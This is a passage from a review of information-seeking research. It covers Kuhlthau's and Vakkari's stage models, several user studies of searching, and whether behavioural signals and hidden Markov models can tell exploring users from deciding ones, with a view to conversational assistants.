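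Kuhlthau also borrows two "moods" from Kelly. In an invitational mood, people are open to new possibilities and take exploratory actions. In an indicative mood, they prefer actions that bring the matter to a close. She expects the invitational mood to help early in a search and the indicative mood to help later.

These moods resemble exploring and deciding, but a mood is an attitude, while exploring and deciding also depend on what a person knows. Someone who has never looked at laptops and writes "just tell me which one to get" is in an indicative mood but can't name any options. The tone of a request may be a better clue to the person's mood than to their stage of the task.

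### Eleven students and three searches

Kuhlthau's model is mainly about what people think and feel. Pertti Vakkari and colleagues at the University of Tampere in Finland studied whether people's searches change as well. In spring 1999, they followed 11 information studies students who were each preparing a research proposal for a master's thesis. The students searched LISA, a library and information science database, at the beginning, middle and end of the term.

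The students gave interviews, kept diaries and thought aloud as they searched. They also filled in a questionnaire based on Kuhlthau's model, which helped the researchers judge each student's stage. The researchers didn't let them use a thesaurus, because new search terms might have come from its lists instead of from a better understanding of the topic.

Pennanen and Vakkari (2000), in *Ongelman jäsentymisen yhteys tiedonhaun muutoksiin tehtäväprosessin aikana*, counted what the students put into their searches. A facet is one aspect of a topic, and operators are the words AND, OR and NOT, which combine terms. For example, "(teenagers OR adolescents) AND sleep" has three terms, two facets and two operators. The averages per student were:

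| | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search statements | 4.6 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Facets | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Terms | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Operators | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

In each later search, the students dropped 59% of the terms from their previous search, and at least 70% of the terms they used were new. Nearly half of the new terms were for related ideas, about a quarter were narrower than the earlier terms, and a tenth or fewer were broader. A system that kept using the words of the first search would soon have been responding to an outdated need.

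The students also used OR more, with its share of operators rising from 3 of 29 at the beginning to 14 of 52 at the end. Pennanen and Vakkari took this as a sign that the students knew more ways to describe each facet of their topic. If so, the number of terms per facet should have risen too, as the researchers had predicted, but it hardly changed (1.39 at the beginning and 1.47 at the end). Practice may explain some of the other increases, since some of the students weren't used to LISA when they began.

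In *Relevanssikriteerien muutokset ja ongelman jäsentyminen tehtäväprosessissa*, Hakala and Vakkari (1999) studied how the same students judged the references they found. The students accepted 39% of the references as at least partly relevant in the first round (86 of 221), 26% in the second (53 of 206) and 36% in the third (63 of 173). The fall in the second round fits Kuhlthau's account, because people without a focus have few grounds for rejecting anything.

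The rise in the third round doesn't fit as well. Hakala and Vakkari attributed it to a change of task. By then the students had finished or presented their proposals, and nearly all were judging references for the whole thesis. About half were still looking for a focus for it. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results.

Accepting a reference was also a poor sign that a student would obtain the document. By the second round, the students had obtained only 15 of the 86 documents they had accepted in the first, and had decided against 60 of the others. Su and colleagues' shoppers, who added items to their carts most often when exploring, may also have been making provisional choices.

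The students' reasons for accepting or rejecting references changed little between rounds. Whether a reference was on topic accounted for over 40% of the reasons in every round. Personal interest rose from 5% to 10%, as Kuhlthau would predict, and recency fell from 5% to 1%. But Vakkari and Hakala (2000), in *Changes in relevance criteria and problem stages in task performance*, report that the students seemed to understand "on topic" differently at different stages, so the same stated reason could hide a change in what a student wanted. The students' reasons changed more when they judged full documents than when they judged references.

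In *Information Search Patterns in Complex Tasks*, Vakkari recalls his 2000 finding that students writing a proposal first looked for background, theories and concepts, and later for facts and empirical results.

*A theory of the task-based information retrieval process* (Vakkari, 2001) combined the results of the thesis study into a tentative theory of how searching changes during a task. The number of publications makes the evidence look broader than it is, because they are based on the same small seminar group, whose members were also studying information searching for their degree. Pennanen and Vakkari called their work a case study and said its results couldn't be generalised.

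### Twenty-two psychology students

A second study, *Changes of search terms and tactics while writing a research proposal* (Vakkari, Pennanen and Serola, 2003), tested the theory on people with a different background. It followed 22 psychology students who were planning a small empirical study. The students searched PsycINFO, a psychology database, at the beginning and end of a seminar.

Only part of the earlier pattern reappeared. The students used more specific terms in the second search, but their tactics and operators stayed much the same. Neither their terms nor their tactics were correlated with how many useful references they found. The researchers concluded that learning about a topic changes how people search only if they already know how to use the system.

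People don't need search operators to talk to an assistant, so the change in vocabulary is more likely to carry over than the change in operator use. But someone who isn't used to assistants might keep sending short, general requests long after they know what they want.

Serola and Vakkari (2005), in *The anticipated and assessed contribution of information types in references retrieved*, also report on 22 psychology students using the same database in the same kind of seminar, so this is probably the same group. At the beginning, the students found less general information and more specific information than they had expected. By the end, they expected general information to matter less and specific information to matter more. They had also become better at recognising which references were useful.

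### Which search tools people use at each stage

Huurdeman, Wilson and Kamps (2016), in *Active and Passive Utility of Search Interface Features in Different Information Seeking Task Stages*, compressed the whole process into about an hour. They asked 24 computer science undergraduates at the University of Nottingham to prepare an essay on virtual reality or self-driving vehicles, whichever they knew less about. There were three tasks of about 15 minutes each:

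1. List at least three possible topics for the essay.
2. Choose one and write a specific question about it.
3. Find about 20 more pages, pick the 5 to 10 most worth citing and, if there was time, draft an answer.

The participants used a search engine with some extra features. Category filters narrowed the results by subject, and a tag cloud displayed common words from the results that people could add to their query. The engine also suggested queries, listed recent ones and let people save pages. The researchers logged clicks, tracked eye movements and asked for ratings after each task. At the end, they asked in which stage or stages each feature had been most useful:

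| Feature | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search box and results | 24 of 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Category filters | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| Tag cloud | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Query suggestions | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Recent queries | 3 | 13 | 17 |
| Saved results | 9 | 16 | 22 |

The click logs are mostly consistent with this. Clicks on the category filters fell from an average of 2.9 in the first task to 0.6 in the third, while clicks on saved pages rose from 0.7 to 6.3. People said the filters and tags gave them ideas at first but soon became too general. They rarely clicked on their recent queries, but some found it useful just to see them. One described working "by looking at those", which is a use that click logs don't record.

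They also used fewer and longer queries after the first task. The average number of queries per person fell from 9.5 in the first task to 5.5 in the second and 5.9 in the third, while the average length rose from 3.2 words to 4.5 and 4.4. One participant went from searching for "autonomous vehicles" to "autonomous vehicles costs insurance industry".

The study's main weakness is that the researchers imposed the stages. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, because nobody can sensibly choose a topic before looking for one, so practice and tiredness could account for some of the changes. Other changes follow from the set-up. The lists of recent queries and saved pages were empty at the start, so they could hardly have been useful then. In the third task, people had to choose pages to cite, which would send them back to their saved pages.

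To check whether the tasks had produced the intended stages, Huurdeman and colleagues asked people what they had been doing. After the first task, the most common answer was "exploring", from 17 people. After both the second and the third, the two most common answers were "focusing" and "collecting". The answers therefore separate the first task from the other two, but not the second from the third. The number and length of queries also changed a lot after the first task and hardly at all after the second. It may be easier to tell whether someone has found a focus than how far they have got since finding it.

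*The Multi-Stage Experience* (Huurdeman, Kamps and Wilson, 2019) reports that a 2017 study of a history search tool, with a similar three-stage design, confirmed the findings on features. That study also imposed the stages, so it can't show whether people behave the same way when they work at their own pace.

### Vakkari's hypotheses

Vakkari's text, a 2018 keynote that he later updated, also contains hypotheses that go well beyond his findings. He expects people without a focus to experiment by replacing one idea in a query with another, read the list of results carefully, open many of them and keep more than they need. Once their understanding settles, he expects them to try to express the whole idea in one query, open fewer results and need fewer attempts. He also makes predictions about dwell time and proposes measures of success for each part of the process.

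Vakkari calls the evidence for these hypotheses "scanty" and asks other researchers to test them. We can roughly check a few against the studies above. In the Nottingham study, people did send fewer and longer queries after the first task. But they didn't open significantly fewer results, and if anything they looked further down the list. In the Tampere study, the number of search statements rose during the term instead of falling, although the students' task had also grown from a proposal to a thesis.

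The number of queries is a poor guide to the stage of a task, because it rose in one study and fell in the other. The shift from general to specific is better supported. The Tampere students added narrower terms, the psychology students used more specific ones and the Nottingham students wrote longer queries. All three groups also reported wanting more specific information later on. Together they included at most 57 people, all of them students working on a piece of writing.

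### One holiday, from first idea to booking

Planning a holiday also starts with a vague wish and ends with definite arrangements. None of these studies followed someone planning a real holiday, so the example below applies their findings by analogy.

Suppose Maya has a week off in October and wants to go somewhere warm. She first asks, "Where is warm in October?" She is exploring, so she needs to hear about a few kinds of place and how they differ, such as how long the flight is or whether the sea is warm enough for swimming.

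Reading makes her less sure at first. One guide calls an island perfect in October and another warns of storms. She also realises she hasn't thought about whether "warm" means warm enough to swim or just warm enough to eat outside. After a few days, she works out that she wants to walk in the mornings, swim in the afternoons and not have to drive. This is her focus. She still can't name a place, so she is still exploring, but now she can ask for "islands with good walks and swimming in October, no car".

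The answers give her a shortlist of Madeira, Crete and Mallorca. She is now deciding between them, and needs the same few facts about each: how much it rains, how warm the sea is and whether buses go to the walks. A general introduction to Crete would have helped her a week ago, but now she would have to search through it to find out about the buses.

Maya chooses Madeira and asks for flights on her dates, so she is executing her choice of destination. But planning the trip raises new questions about where to stay and which walks to do, and she has only begun to explore those. In Shah and colleagues' tree of tasks, each branch can be at a different stage. Maya could ask for a flight and for ideas about walks in the same message, and a single label would be wrong for one of those requests.

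She could also ask "what's Madeira like in October?" at any point, and need a different answer each time:

| When she asks | State | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before she has a shortlist | Exploring | What kind of place it is and how it differs from other warm places |
| While choosing among three islands | Deciding | Rain, sea temperature and buses, with the same facts for Crete and Mallorca |
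| After booking her flight | Executing | What to pack for the weather |

### People who go back

Suppose that before Maya books, she finds that flights to Madeira cost twice what she can afford. She might go back to deciding between the other two islands. If those are also too expensive, she might give up on swimming and start exploring again, looking for somewhere closer to home.

Other researchers have long argued that real searches are like this. In *The Design of Browsing and Berrypicking Techniques for the Online Search Interface* (1989), Marcia Bates compared searching to picking berries, which grow scattered over the bushes. People gather useful pieces one at a time, and each piece can change what they look for next. Allen Foster went further in his nonlinear model (2004), which he based on interviews with interdisciplinary researchers. He described opening up a topic, getting oriented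 and consolidating as activities that people move between in any order.

Bates's argument is mostly a problem for systems that treat the first query as a fixed statement of the user's need. Kuhlthau and Vakkari can accept it because they also think that needs change. Foster raises a more serious objection to their models by denying that the stages have a standard order.

The Tampere studies give this objection some support. Pennanen and Vakkari acknowledge that people may be in several stages at once, and that searches often go in cycles. They found it hard to assign each student to one of Kuhlthau's six stages, especially in the last round, so they reduced the stages to three: before, during and after finding a focus. Hakala and Vakkari had the same difficulty. The students who had finished a proposal and were looking for a focus for their thesis had, in effect, gone back to an earlier stage.

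The objection undermines any system that assumes people only move forward. It doesn't undermine the distinction between having a focus and not having one, since a person can lose a focus and find another. It also doesn't affect the finding that people want different information before and after they find a focus.

Going back to exploring makes the stage harder to recognise from wording, though. When Maya starts exploring again, she already knows about sea temperatures and bus routes. She might ask for "somewhere within three hours of home with coastal walks I can reach by bus", which makes her sound close to a decision even though she has no particular place in mind.

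## Which behavioural signals hold up

People who are exploring can sound close to a decision, so their behaviour might be a better guide than their wording. Search researchers have tested how long people stay on a page, how they move the mouse, how far they scroll and how each query differs from the last. For each signal, we need to know what it distinguishes, under what conditions it works, and whether the result has held up with other people.

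### Time spent on a page

Dwell time is attractive because measuring it takes no effort from the user. Several early studies found that people keep useful documents open longer than useless ones, but most of them covered a single activity, such as reading news or looking for a job. In *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*, Kelly and Belkin (2004) tested whether this pattern holds across the many things people do online.

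Seven doctoral students each received a laptop with software that recorded what they did on it for 14 weeks. Once a week, they went through a selection of the pages they had opened, assigned each page to a task they had named themselves, and rated its usefulness for that task from 1 to 7. One student listed six broad tasks, such as "shopping", and another listed 33, including "purchase mandolin". Together, the students rated 4,845 pages.

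For six of the seven students, Kelly and Belkin found no significant relationship between how long a page was open and how useful the student thought it was. For the seventh, the only significant differences were between pages rated 1 and pages rated 6 or 7. One student consistently kept pages open longer than everyone else, and another consistently closed them sooner. The task made a clearer difference. Display times varied significantly between tasks for five of the seven students, one of whom spent longer on news pages than on shopping pages.

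Kelly and Belkin's results are better evidence against using one dwell-time cut-off for every user and task than against any link between dwell time and usefulness. The students had chosen to open every page they rated, and their average ratings ranged from 4.6 to 6.1. With relatively few useless pages to compare, a real relationship would be hard to detect. Kelly and Belkin also said that their sample of seven students wasn't suitable for generalising.

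Dwell time was also hard to measure. The software on the laptops sometimes shut down, so the researchers also had times from a separate server that recorded page requests. For the 2,776 pages with both figures, the two were practically unrelated (correlation 0.013). The researchers therefore used only the laptop times, which covered 58% of the data. The figures probably differed because the laptop software detected when a student switched to another program, whereas the server recorded only the next page request. Dwell times from search logs have the same weakness as the server times.

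### Fitting the cut-off to the task

White and Kelly (2006), in *A Study on the Effects of Personalization and Task Information on Implicit Feedback Performance*, used the same students' logs to test whether dwell time works better with a different cut-off for each task or each person. Their system treated a page as relevant if the student had kept it open for at least a set number of seconds. It then added six words from the relevant pages to the query and searched again, so better cut-offs should lead to better results.

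The cut-offs for counting a page as relevant were chosen from the median display times of 412 pages and tested on the other 2,329. The single cut-off for all students and tasks was 11 seconds. Cut-offs set by task included 6 seconds for shopping and selling, 23 for news and weather, and 29 for teaching. Cut-offs set for each student ranged from 4 to 49 seconds. The task-based system would count a page kept open for ten seconds as relevant for shopping but not for news.

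The table compares each version with the single cut-off. The figures are changes in mean average precision, which measures how well a system ranks relevant pages above the rest:

| Cut-off fitted to | After 1 page of feedback | 2 pages | 5 pages | 10 pages | 20 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | +4% | −12% | +13% | +13% | +20% |
| Person | −9% | −11% | +3% | −13% | −26% |
| Both | −3% | −10% | −7% | −8% | −8% |

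Fitting the cut-off to the task helped, but the effect was statistically significant only from the tenth page of feedback onward. By the twentieth page, each average was based on only 11 to 14 pairings of a student with a task type.

Fitting the cut-off to the person made the results worse, which is surprising given how much the students' habits differed. White and Kelly suggested that different people doing the same kind of task may behave more alike than one person doing different kinds. They also had little data on some students, one of whom had only 72 pages in the whole collection.

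This study used the same seven people as the earlier one, so it isn't an independent replication. "Task" here meant a kind of activity, not a stage. A student who was shopping could have been exploring, deciding or executing, and the same 6-second cut-off would have applied. The system also had to know the task in advance, so White and Kelly assumed that users would be willing to name it.

Their system used implicit relevance feedback, which infers from users' behaviour which documents are relevant instead of asking them. White had studied the method in 2005 with Ian Ruthven and Joemon Jose. White and Kelly report that earlier research found its value varies with the task, the user's experience and the stage of the search, so a behaviour that is good evidence at one point in a search can be poor evidence later.

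### Why dwell time can't reveal the stage by itself

Liu and Belkin (2015), in *Personalizing information retrieval for multi-session tasks*, tested the effect of stage more directly. They had 24 people come to a laboratory three times, each time to work on a different part of a larger task. Knowing the stage helped the researchers infer from certain kinds of dwell time whether a document was useful, but only in some types of task. Knowing how familiar a person was with the topic also helped, and helped more than knowing the stage when both were available.

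That is useful for a system that already knows the stage and wants to find out which documents are helping. A system that is trying to infer the stage has the opposite problem. Suppose that people stay on a page for more than 30 seconds at these invented rates:

| | Useful pages | Useless pages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 80% | 40% |
| Deciding | 40% | 10% |

A user who spends a long time on 40% of pages may be exploring and finding nothing useful, or deciding and finding every page useful. Recording more dwell times wouldn't show which, because both users would keep producing the same 40%. The system needs to know the stage to interpret dwell time, so it can't infer the stage from dwell time alone.

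A separate clue would resolve the circularity. If the person says the pages were useful, the same 40% suggests they are deciding. If they have just asked for a comparison of two named models, they are probably deciding, and the long visits suggest that the pages are helping.

Dwell time could also help a system tell explorers from deciders if it knew what share of pages people find useful. If people found half the pages useful at both stages, explorers would stay more than 30 seconds on 60% of pages and deciders on 25%. But a system seldom knows this share, which probably changes during a task as people learn what to look for.

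### Mouse movements and the intention to buy

In *Exploring Searcher Interactions for Distinguishing Types of Commercial Intent*, Guo and Agichtein (2010) tried to tell from people's behaviour on a results page whether they were researching a product or buying one. Ten university students and staff each had two sessions. In one they researched something they might buy in future, and in the other they tried to buy something they wanted immediately. Guo and Agichtein assigned these intents, so their labels didn't depend on the behaviour they were testing.

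The two intents, research and purchase, only partly match the stages of exploring and deciding. Research can include both stages. Someone told to buy may already have chosen a model or may still need to compare several, so the purchase sessions probably mix deciding with executing.

The program used six groups of signals. Four came mainly from the search itself: the wording of the query, the text of the results page, how well the results and advertisements matched the query, and whether the query repeated or changed an earlier one. The fifth covered clicks and the time people spent on the pages they opened. The sixth covered behaviour on the results page, including how soon people moved the mouse, how far and fast it moved, and how it turned.

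Guo and Agichtein trained the program on searches by seven people and tested it on searches by the other three. It classified 81.8% of the test searches correctly, compared with 65.9% for always guessing "research". A program that used only the queries did worse than the constant guess, at 56.8%. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of just 44 searches, of which the full program got 36 right and the constant guess 29, so the full program's advantage seems to be seven searches in a test on three people.

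Mouse movements also contributed less than the study's premise might suggest. Removing the group of clues that included them lowered accuracy to 75%, or three more mistakes. Accuracy fell further when any one of the other groups was removed: the query, the clicks, the match between query and results, or the context. However, there were too few searches to tell which group is best.

A later dissertation, Guo's *Modeling Rich Interactions for Web Search Intent Inference, Ranking and Evaluation* (2012), reports a much higher accuracy of 96.7%, apparently for the same ten people. This time the program learned from the first 90% of each person's searches and was tested on the rest. An accuracy of 96.7% would match 29 correct answers out of 30.

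This second test was probably much easier. Its searches seem to come from the same sessions as the training searches, so the program may have recognised the product instead of the intent. If someone researched cameras and then bought shoes, for example, the word "camera" would be enough to identify the research session. A program that used only the queries also improved, from 56.8% in the first test to 86.7% in the second, as we would expect if this happened. The first test is closer to how a system would be used with a new user.

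Guo also applied the program to searches by 440 users of Emory University's libraries in late 2008. They clicked on an advertisement on 9.7% of the pages that the program labelled "purchase" and 4.1% of those it labelled "research". This suggests that the program had learned something beyond the habits of ten people. But people also click on advertisements for other reasons; one searcher who wanted a list of cable channels did so after finding the ordinary results unsatisfactory. All 440 users had clicked on at least one advertisement during the period, so they may not be typical.

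Guo and Agichtein (2010) also report in *Ready to buy or just browsing?* that mouse movements and scrolling improved the detection of searchers' goals, both in controlled studies and in logs from hundreds of people. This supports their other results but is not independent confirmation of them.

Mouse movements are most misleading when people don't use the mouse as they read. In one of Guo's examples, the cursor stayed near the search box while the person's eyes moved all over the page. Mouse movements can also make someone who is lost and gives up look like someone who knows where to go. In a sample of 300 searches, 85 ended without a click on any result, and the mouse movements in such searches looked similar to those of people heading for a particular website.

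### Exploring or struggling

Someone who sends one query after another may be exploring a topic or struggling to find something specific. *Struggling or Exploring?* (Hassan, White and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of each, and in both the person sent four queries and opened several pages. The struggling searcher sent queries about tax software over half an hour, mostly trying to find out whether they had to buy it again every year. The exploring searcher moved from career advice to articles on employment issues and then asked what a résumé was.

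The researchers sampled 3,000 sessions from four weeks of US Bing logs from March 2013, each with at least three different queries on a related subject. Crowdworkers examined the queries, results, clicks and times, then labelled 40% of the sessions as exploring, 36% as struggling and 23% as exploring with some struggle, so they saw some struggle in 59% of these long sessions. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 when the two exploring labels counted as one.

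The number of queries was no help in separating the groups. Exploring sessions had an average of 4.50 different queries and struggling sessions had 4.36, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The way the queries changed was more informative. Hassan and colleagues measured the similarity of two queries, after removing common words such as "the", as

similarity = shared words / (words in one query + words in the other − shared words)

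If someone changes "laptop fan noise fix" to "laptop fan noise stop", the queries have four words each and share three, so their similarity is 3 / (4 + 4 − 3) = 0.6. For "laptop screen types" and "laptop battery life", it is 1 / (3 + 3 − 1) = 0.2. The researchers also counted misspellings and words with related meanings as matches, but these calculations include only exact matches.

People who were struggling kept sending queries that resembled their first one, while people who were exploring sent queries that differed more from it. Explorers also clicked on more results, although the difference was significant only from the fourth query onwards.

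Explorers also generally stayed longer on the pages they opened. But strugglers often found what they wanted with their last query and then stayed on the page, so their average dwell time rose towards the end of the session. Excluding the last query, it fell as the session went on. A long visit can therefore mean either that a user is exploring or that a struggling user has found what they wanted.

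The researchers then trained a program to tell the two groups apart, counting "exploring with struggle" as exploring:

| What the program could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing: always answering "exploring" | 64% |
| First query, its topic and how other people behaved after sending it | 73.6% |
| The above and behaviour after the first query | 74.2% |
| Behaviour after two queries | 75.7% |
| Behaviour after three queries | 80.4% |
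| The whole session | 81.7% |

More than half of the program's improvement over the constant guess came after a single query, before the person had done anything else. Some topics attract more exploring. People searching for clothes or travel guides were usually exploring, while those looking for downloads or software were more often struggling. Knowing the topic gives a better base rate but can't distinguish two people who send the same query for different reasons.

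The early predictions would also be harder to make in practice. Hassan and colleagues tested the program only on sessions they knew would contain at least three queries. After the first query, a live system can't determine whether there will be a second.

The labels are also somewhat circular. The researchers defined exploring as covering several aspects of a topic and said struggling sessions usually cover just one, so a crowdworker who saw four similar queries had good reason to choose "struggling". The researchers acknowledged that the program may have learned what mattered to the crowdworkers rather than what the searchers were experiencing.

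Two other findings make the pattern more believable. Hassan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people working on difficult searches also kept their new queries close to the first. That result doesn't depend on an outsider's guess about who was struggling. Explorers' queries also drifted apart in the shopping logs of Su and colleagues, although those labels were circular in a similar way.

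However, staying close to the first query is not a reliable sign of struggling, because Su and colleagues found the same behaviour in people who were comparing products or looking for a particular one. A buyer who searches for the battery life of one laptop and then of another sends two nearly identical queries without any difficulty. Hassan and colleagues had no category for deciding, so their program would have to classify this buyer as either exploring or struggling.

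A user can also be exploring and struggling at the same time. Kuhlthau thought confusion was normal early in a complex task, and nearly a quarter of the Bing sessions combined exploring with struggling. Labelling all of those sessions as exploring hides people who might welcome help.

Even an imperfect prediction of whether the user was struggling helped to judge whether a search had succeeded. Adding it to an existing method raised accuracy from 70.8% to 74.1%, and adding the crowdworkers' own labels raised it to 76.8%. But the same crowdworkers had judged success, so someone who saw a session as a struggle may have been more inclined to call it a failure.

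### Exploratory search and lookup

Athukorala, Głowacka and colleagues (2016), in *Is Exploratory Search Different?*, tested signals that a system could use while someone was still on the first page of results. They recruited 32 computer scientists to search for research papers on machine learning, and analysed data from the 30 who did well enough on the tasks. Each person did six tasks. These are the averages for the first query:

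| Task | Time until the next query or the end | Time reading opened documents | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about a topic | 493 seconds | 307 seconds | 1.8 |
| Planning a talk | 241 seconds | 133 seconds | 1.1 |
| Comparing two methods | 219 seconds | 121 seconds | 1.2 |
| Answering a question with several answers | 197 seconds | 122 seconds | 0.9 |
| Finding a known paper | 191 seconds | 90 seconds | 0.9 |
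| Finding a fact | 116 seconds | 51 seconds | 0.8 |

The researchers classed the first three tasks as exploratory and the last three as lookup. Of the exploratory tasks, only learning about a topic differed significantly from all three lookup tasks on these measures. People comparing two methods spent almost exactly as long reading as people answering a question.

A program could separate learning and planning from finding a fact or a known paper with 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy fell to 60.3% when the other two tasks were included. It was worst at recognising comparison, with an AUC of 0.528, barely better than chance.

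Comparison is the closest of these tasks to deciding, so this is a bad sign for systems that need to recognise when a user is deciding. However, the participants were collecting material for an essay on how two methods differed and didn't have to choose between them. A real buyer might behave more distinctively.

When the researchers relabelled question answering as exploratory, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 75.6%. Relabelling comparison as lookup instead raised it to 69.2%. They tried these changes after seeing which tasks the program classified poorly, so the improvement needs testing on new people. It still suggests that "exploratory" and "lookup" are poor guides to how people behave when a task has features of both.

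The length of the first query was one of the better signals. People who were learning or planning sent shorter first queries than people looking for a fact or a known paper. A typical query for learning was "reinforcement learning", while someone looking for a paper might type a whole question. Su and colleagues' shoppers and Huurdeman's students in Nottingham showed a similar pattern.

A short query doesn't always mean an open-ended goal. People who were asked to list three sampling methods had a precise question, but they often started by searching for "sampling methods" because they didn't know enough about the topic to be more specific.

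Scrolling is a less consistent signal. When Athukorala and colleagues showed 40 results on a page, people scrolled further down in exploratory tasks than when looking for a fact or a known paper, but only after the first click. Su and colleagues' laboratory study and the Nottingham study both hinted at the opposite. People may scroll to get an overview, to check carefully, or because the top results are bad.

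The Helsinki study also avoided the problem of struggling searchers by adjusting the tasks until people found them moderately difficult and excluding participants who did badly on more than one task. This makes the effect of the task easier to see, but 85% is probably too optimistic for ordinary searches, in which some people are failing.

### Why the results are hard to compare

*Feature Modulation to Improve Struggle Detection in Web Search* (2021) describes a trade-off found throughout this research. Laboratory studies can examine people's difficulties closely, but cost usually limits them to small groups and a few tasks. Log studies can be much larger, but outsiders usually have to label the data afterwards. For example, Guo and Agichtein knew what their ten participants were trying to do, while Hassan and colleagues had 3,000 sessions but had to rely on crowdworkers' judgments of them.

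Inconsistent definitions are another obstacle. Soufan (2022), in *Searching the literature*, notes that researchers agree little on what exploratory search means. In the studies above, exploring could mean browsing for clothes out of boredom, covering several aspects of a topic or comparing two methods for an essay. When two of these studies give different results for a signal, the signal may be unreliable, or the researchers may have studied different things. Medlar, Kotkov and Głowacka (2023), who reviewed studies of exploratory search, also found problems with current research practices and suggested improvements.

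The most important gap in this evidence concerns deciding. White and Kelly's tasks were kinds of activity, Guo and Agichtein combined deciding with other stages, Hassan and colleagues had no label for it, and Athukorala and colleagues' nearest equivalent was the task their program classified least accurately. The evidence for separating exploring from executing is stronger, because people with open-ended goals behave more differently from people with precise ones.

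### The signals compared

The ratings below reflect how many people each result covers, where the labels came from, and whether the signal indicated the same thing in more than one study.

| Signal | What it may indicate | Main confounder | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long dwell time | A useful page | The task, the person's habits and the stage | Weak as a general rule: Kelly and Belkin found a link for one student in seven |
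| Dwell time with a cut-off for each task | A useful page | The system must already know the task | Weak: White and Kelly used the same seven students |
| Mouse movements | Researching or buying | People who read without moving the mouse, or who give up | Weak: ten people, plus indirect support from advertisement clicks |
| Scrolling further down | An open-ended goal | Careful checking, poor results and page layout | Mixed: studies point in different directions |
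| Short first query | An open-ended goal | Unfamiliarity with the topic | Moderate: similar results in three quite different groups |
| Many queries in a session | Exploring or struggling | Each looks like the other | Good evidence that the number alone can't separate them, from 3,000 sessions |
| Queries that move away from the first | Exploring | Labels that outsiders based on the same queries | Moderate: two sets of logs agree, with some support from difficult assigned searches |
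| Queries that stay close to the first | Struggling, deciding or executing | Any of the three can produce them | Moderate for ruling out exploring, weak for choosing among the rest |
| Topic of the first query | How common exploring is for that topic | People with different aims send the same query | Moderate: one large set of logs |
| Implicit relevance feedback | Which documents a person finds relevant | The task, experience and stage | Unproven as a sign of stage, because the stage affects how well it works |

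## Estimating the stage during a conversation

No single behaviour reliably shows whether a person is exploring or deciding, and people can change stage partway through a task. A system might do better by combining evidence from several successive actions. Search researchers have tried this in the laboratory, and some 2026 work on assistants tracks what users want from one message to the next.

### Predicting states in a search task

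*Identifying and Predicting the States of Complex Search Tasks* (Liu, Sarkar and Shah, 2020) reports two laboratory studies. In the first, 40 journalism undergraduates each did two assignments of up to 20 minutes, such as checking a news story or finding interesting facts about a fish called the coelacanth. The researchers then replayed each session to the student one query at a time. For each query, the student picked what they had been trying to do from a list of 20 intentions. Together, the students labelled 693 queries.

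Students could pick several intentions at once, so the researchers used a clustering program to group queries with similar combinations. They interpreted the groups as four states:

| State | Share of queries | Typical intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 54.3% | Finding specific information, or more to search for, on a path already begun |
| Known-item | 18.2% | Finding and obtaining specific information |
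| Exploratory | 16.6% | Finding something to start searching with |
| Learn and evaluate | 10.9% | Learning about the subject, judging pages and saving them |

These states describe single steps, so one task stage can contain several of them. Someone exploring laptops might look for a starting point, read about processors and then look up one specific fact. The learning and evaluating state includes picking the best of several useful items, which resembles deciding. But the students were choosing web pages for an assignment and had nothing to commit to.

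The researchers then tried to predict the state from behaviour alone. Their programs used the length of the query and how it differed from the last one, the numbers of clicks, pages opened and bookmarks, and the time spent on results and on other pages. The best program classified 59.4% of queries correctly, compared with 54.3% for always guessing "exploitation".

The second study worked better. Before each query, 26 people answered a pop-up about what problem they were having and what help they wanted. Their answers fell into six states, including having no problem, having too much information and not knowing how to express the need. The best program predicted these states with 58.7% accuracy, against 36.1% for always guessing "no problem". It may be easier to infer from behaviour that someone is having trouble than what they are trying to do. The evidence is limited, though, because the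 six states came from only 216 queries and the researchers tested on just a fifth of their data.

Adding a person's earlier behaviour in the session to data from the current query helped little. It raised the best accuracy from 58.8% to 59.4% in the first study and lowered it from 58.7% to 57.7% in the second. But the programs received only averages of the earlier behaviour, which hide the order of events. They also didn't use the person's previous state, which might have been more informative.

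The order of states seemed to matter. People often stayed in one state for several queries or returned to one they had left. Students looking for interesting facts had a 50% chance of remaining in the exploratory state from one query to the next, while those checking a news story moved to known-item searches more often. *State-Aware Meta-Evaluation of Evaluation Metrics in Interactive Information Retrieval* (Liu and Yu, 2021) also reports that search behaviour can predict a user's state.

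### How a hidden Markov model updates an estimate

A hidden Markov model is a standard way to use the order of events to estimate the stage. The stage is a "hidden" state because the system can't observe it and has to infer it from the user's actions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current one. Liu and colleagues didn't fit such a model, but they measured the two things it needs: how often people move between states and how they behave in each.

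After each action, the model updates its estimate in two steps. It first allows for the chance that the person has changed stage since the last action. It then applies Bayes' rule to the latest action, with the result of the first step as the base rate, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

P(stage now | all actions) ∝ P(latest action | stage now) × Σ P(stage now | previous stage) × P(previous stage | earlier actions)

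The sum runs over every stage the person could have been in before.

Suppose a system estimates a 70% chance that a user is exploring and a 30% chance that they are deciding. Between one query and the next, 20% of explorers start deciding and 10% of deciders go back to exploring. Before the next query arrives, the chance that the user is exploring is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%, and the chance that they are deciding is 41%.

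The next query names two laptops. If deciders send such a query 30% of the time and explorers 5% of the time, the two products are 0.41 × 0.30 = 0.123 and 0.59 × 0.05 = 0.0295. Dividing each by their total gives an 81% chance of deciding and a 19% chance of exploring. (All these numbers are invented.)

The model's simplicity causes two problems. It treats all exploring users alike, although someone who has returned to exploring after rejecting a shortlist knows far more than a beginner. A separate state for people who have gone back would help but would need more data. The basic model also assumes that, at a given stage, each action is independent of the others. If a user states the same budget in three messages, the model could count one piece of evidence three times.

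*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) similarly treats the user's intent in a conversation with an assistant as a hidden state that can change between messages. The assistant has to infer it from what the user writes. The framework also includes the assistant's replies, which is important for task stages because a good overview of laptops may move a user from exploring to deciding.

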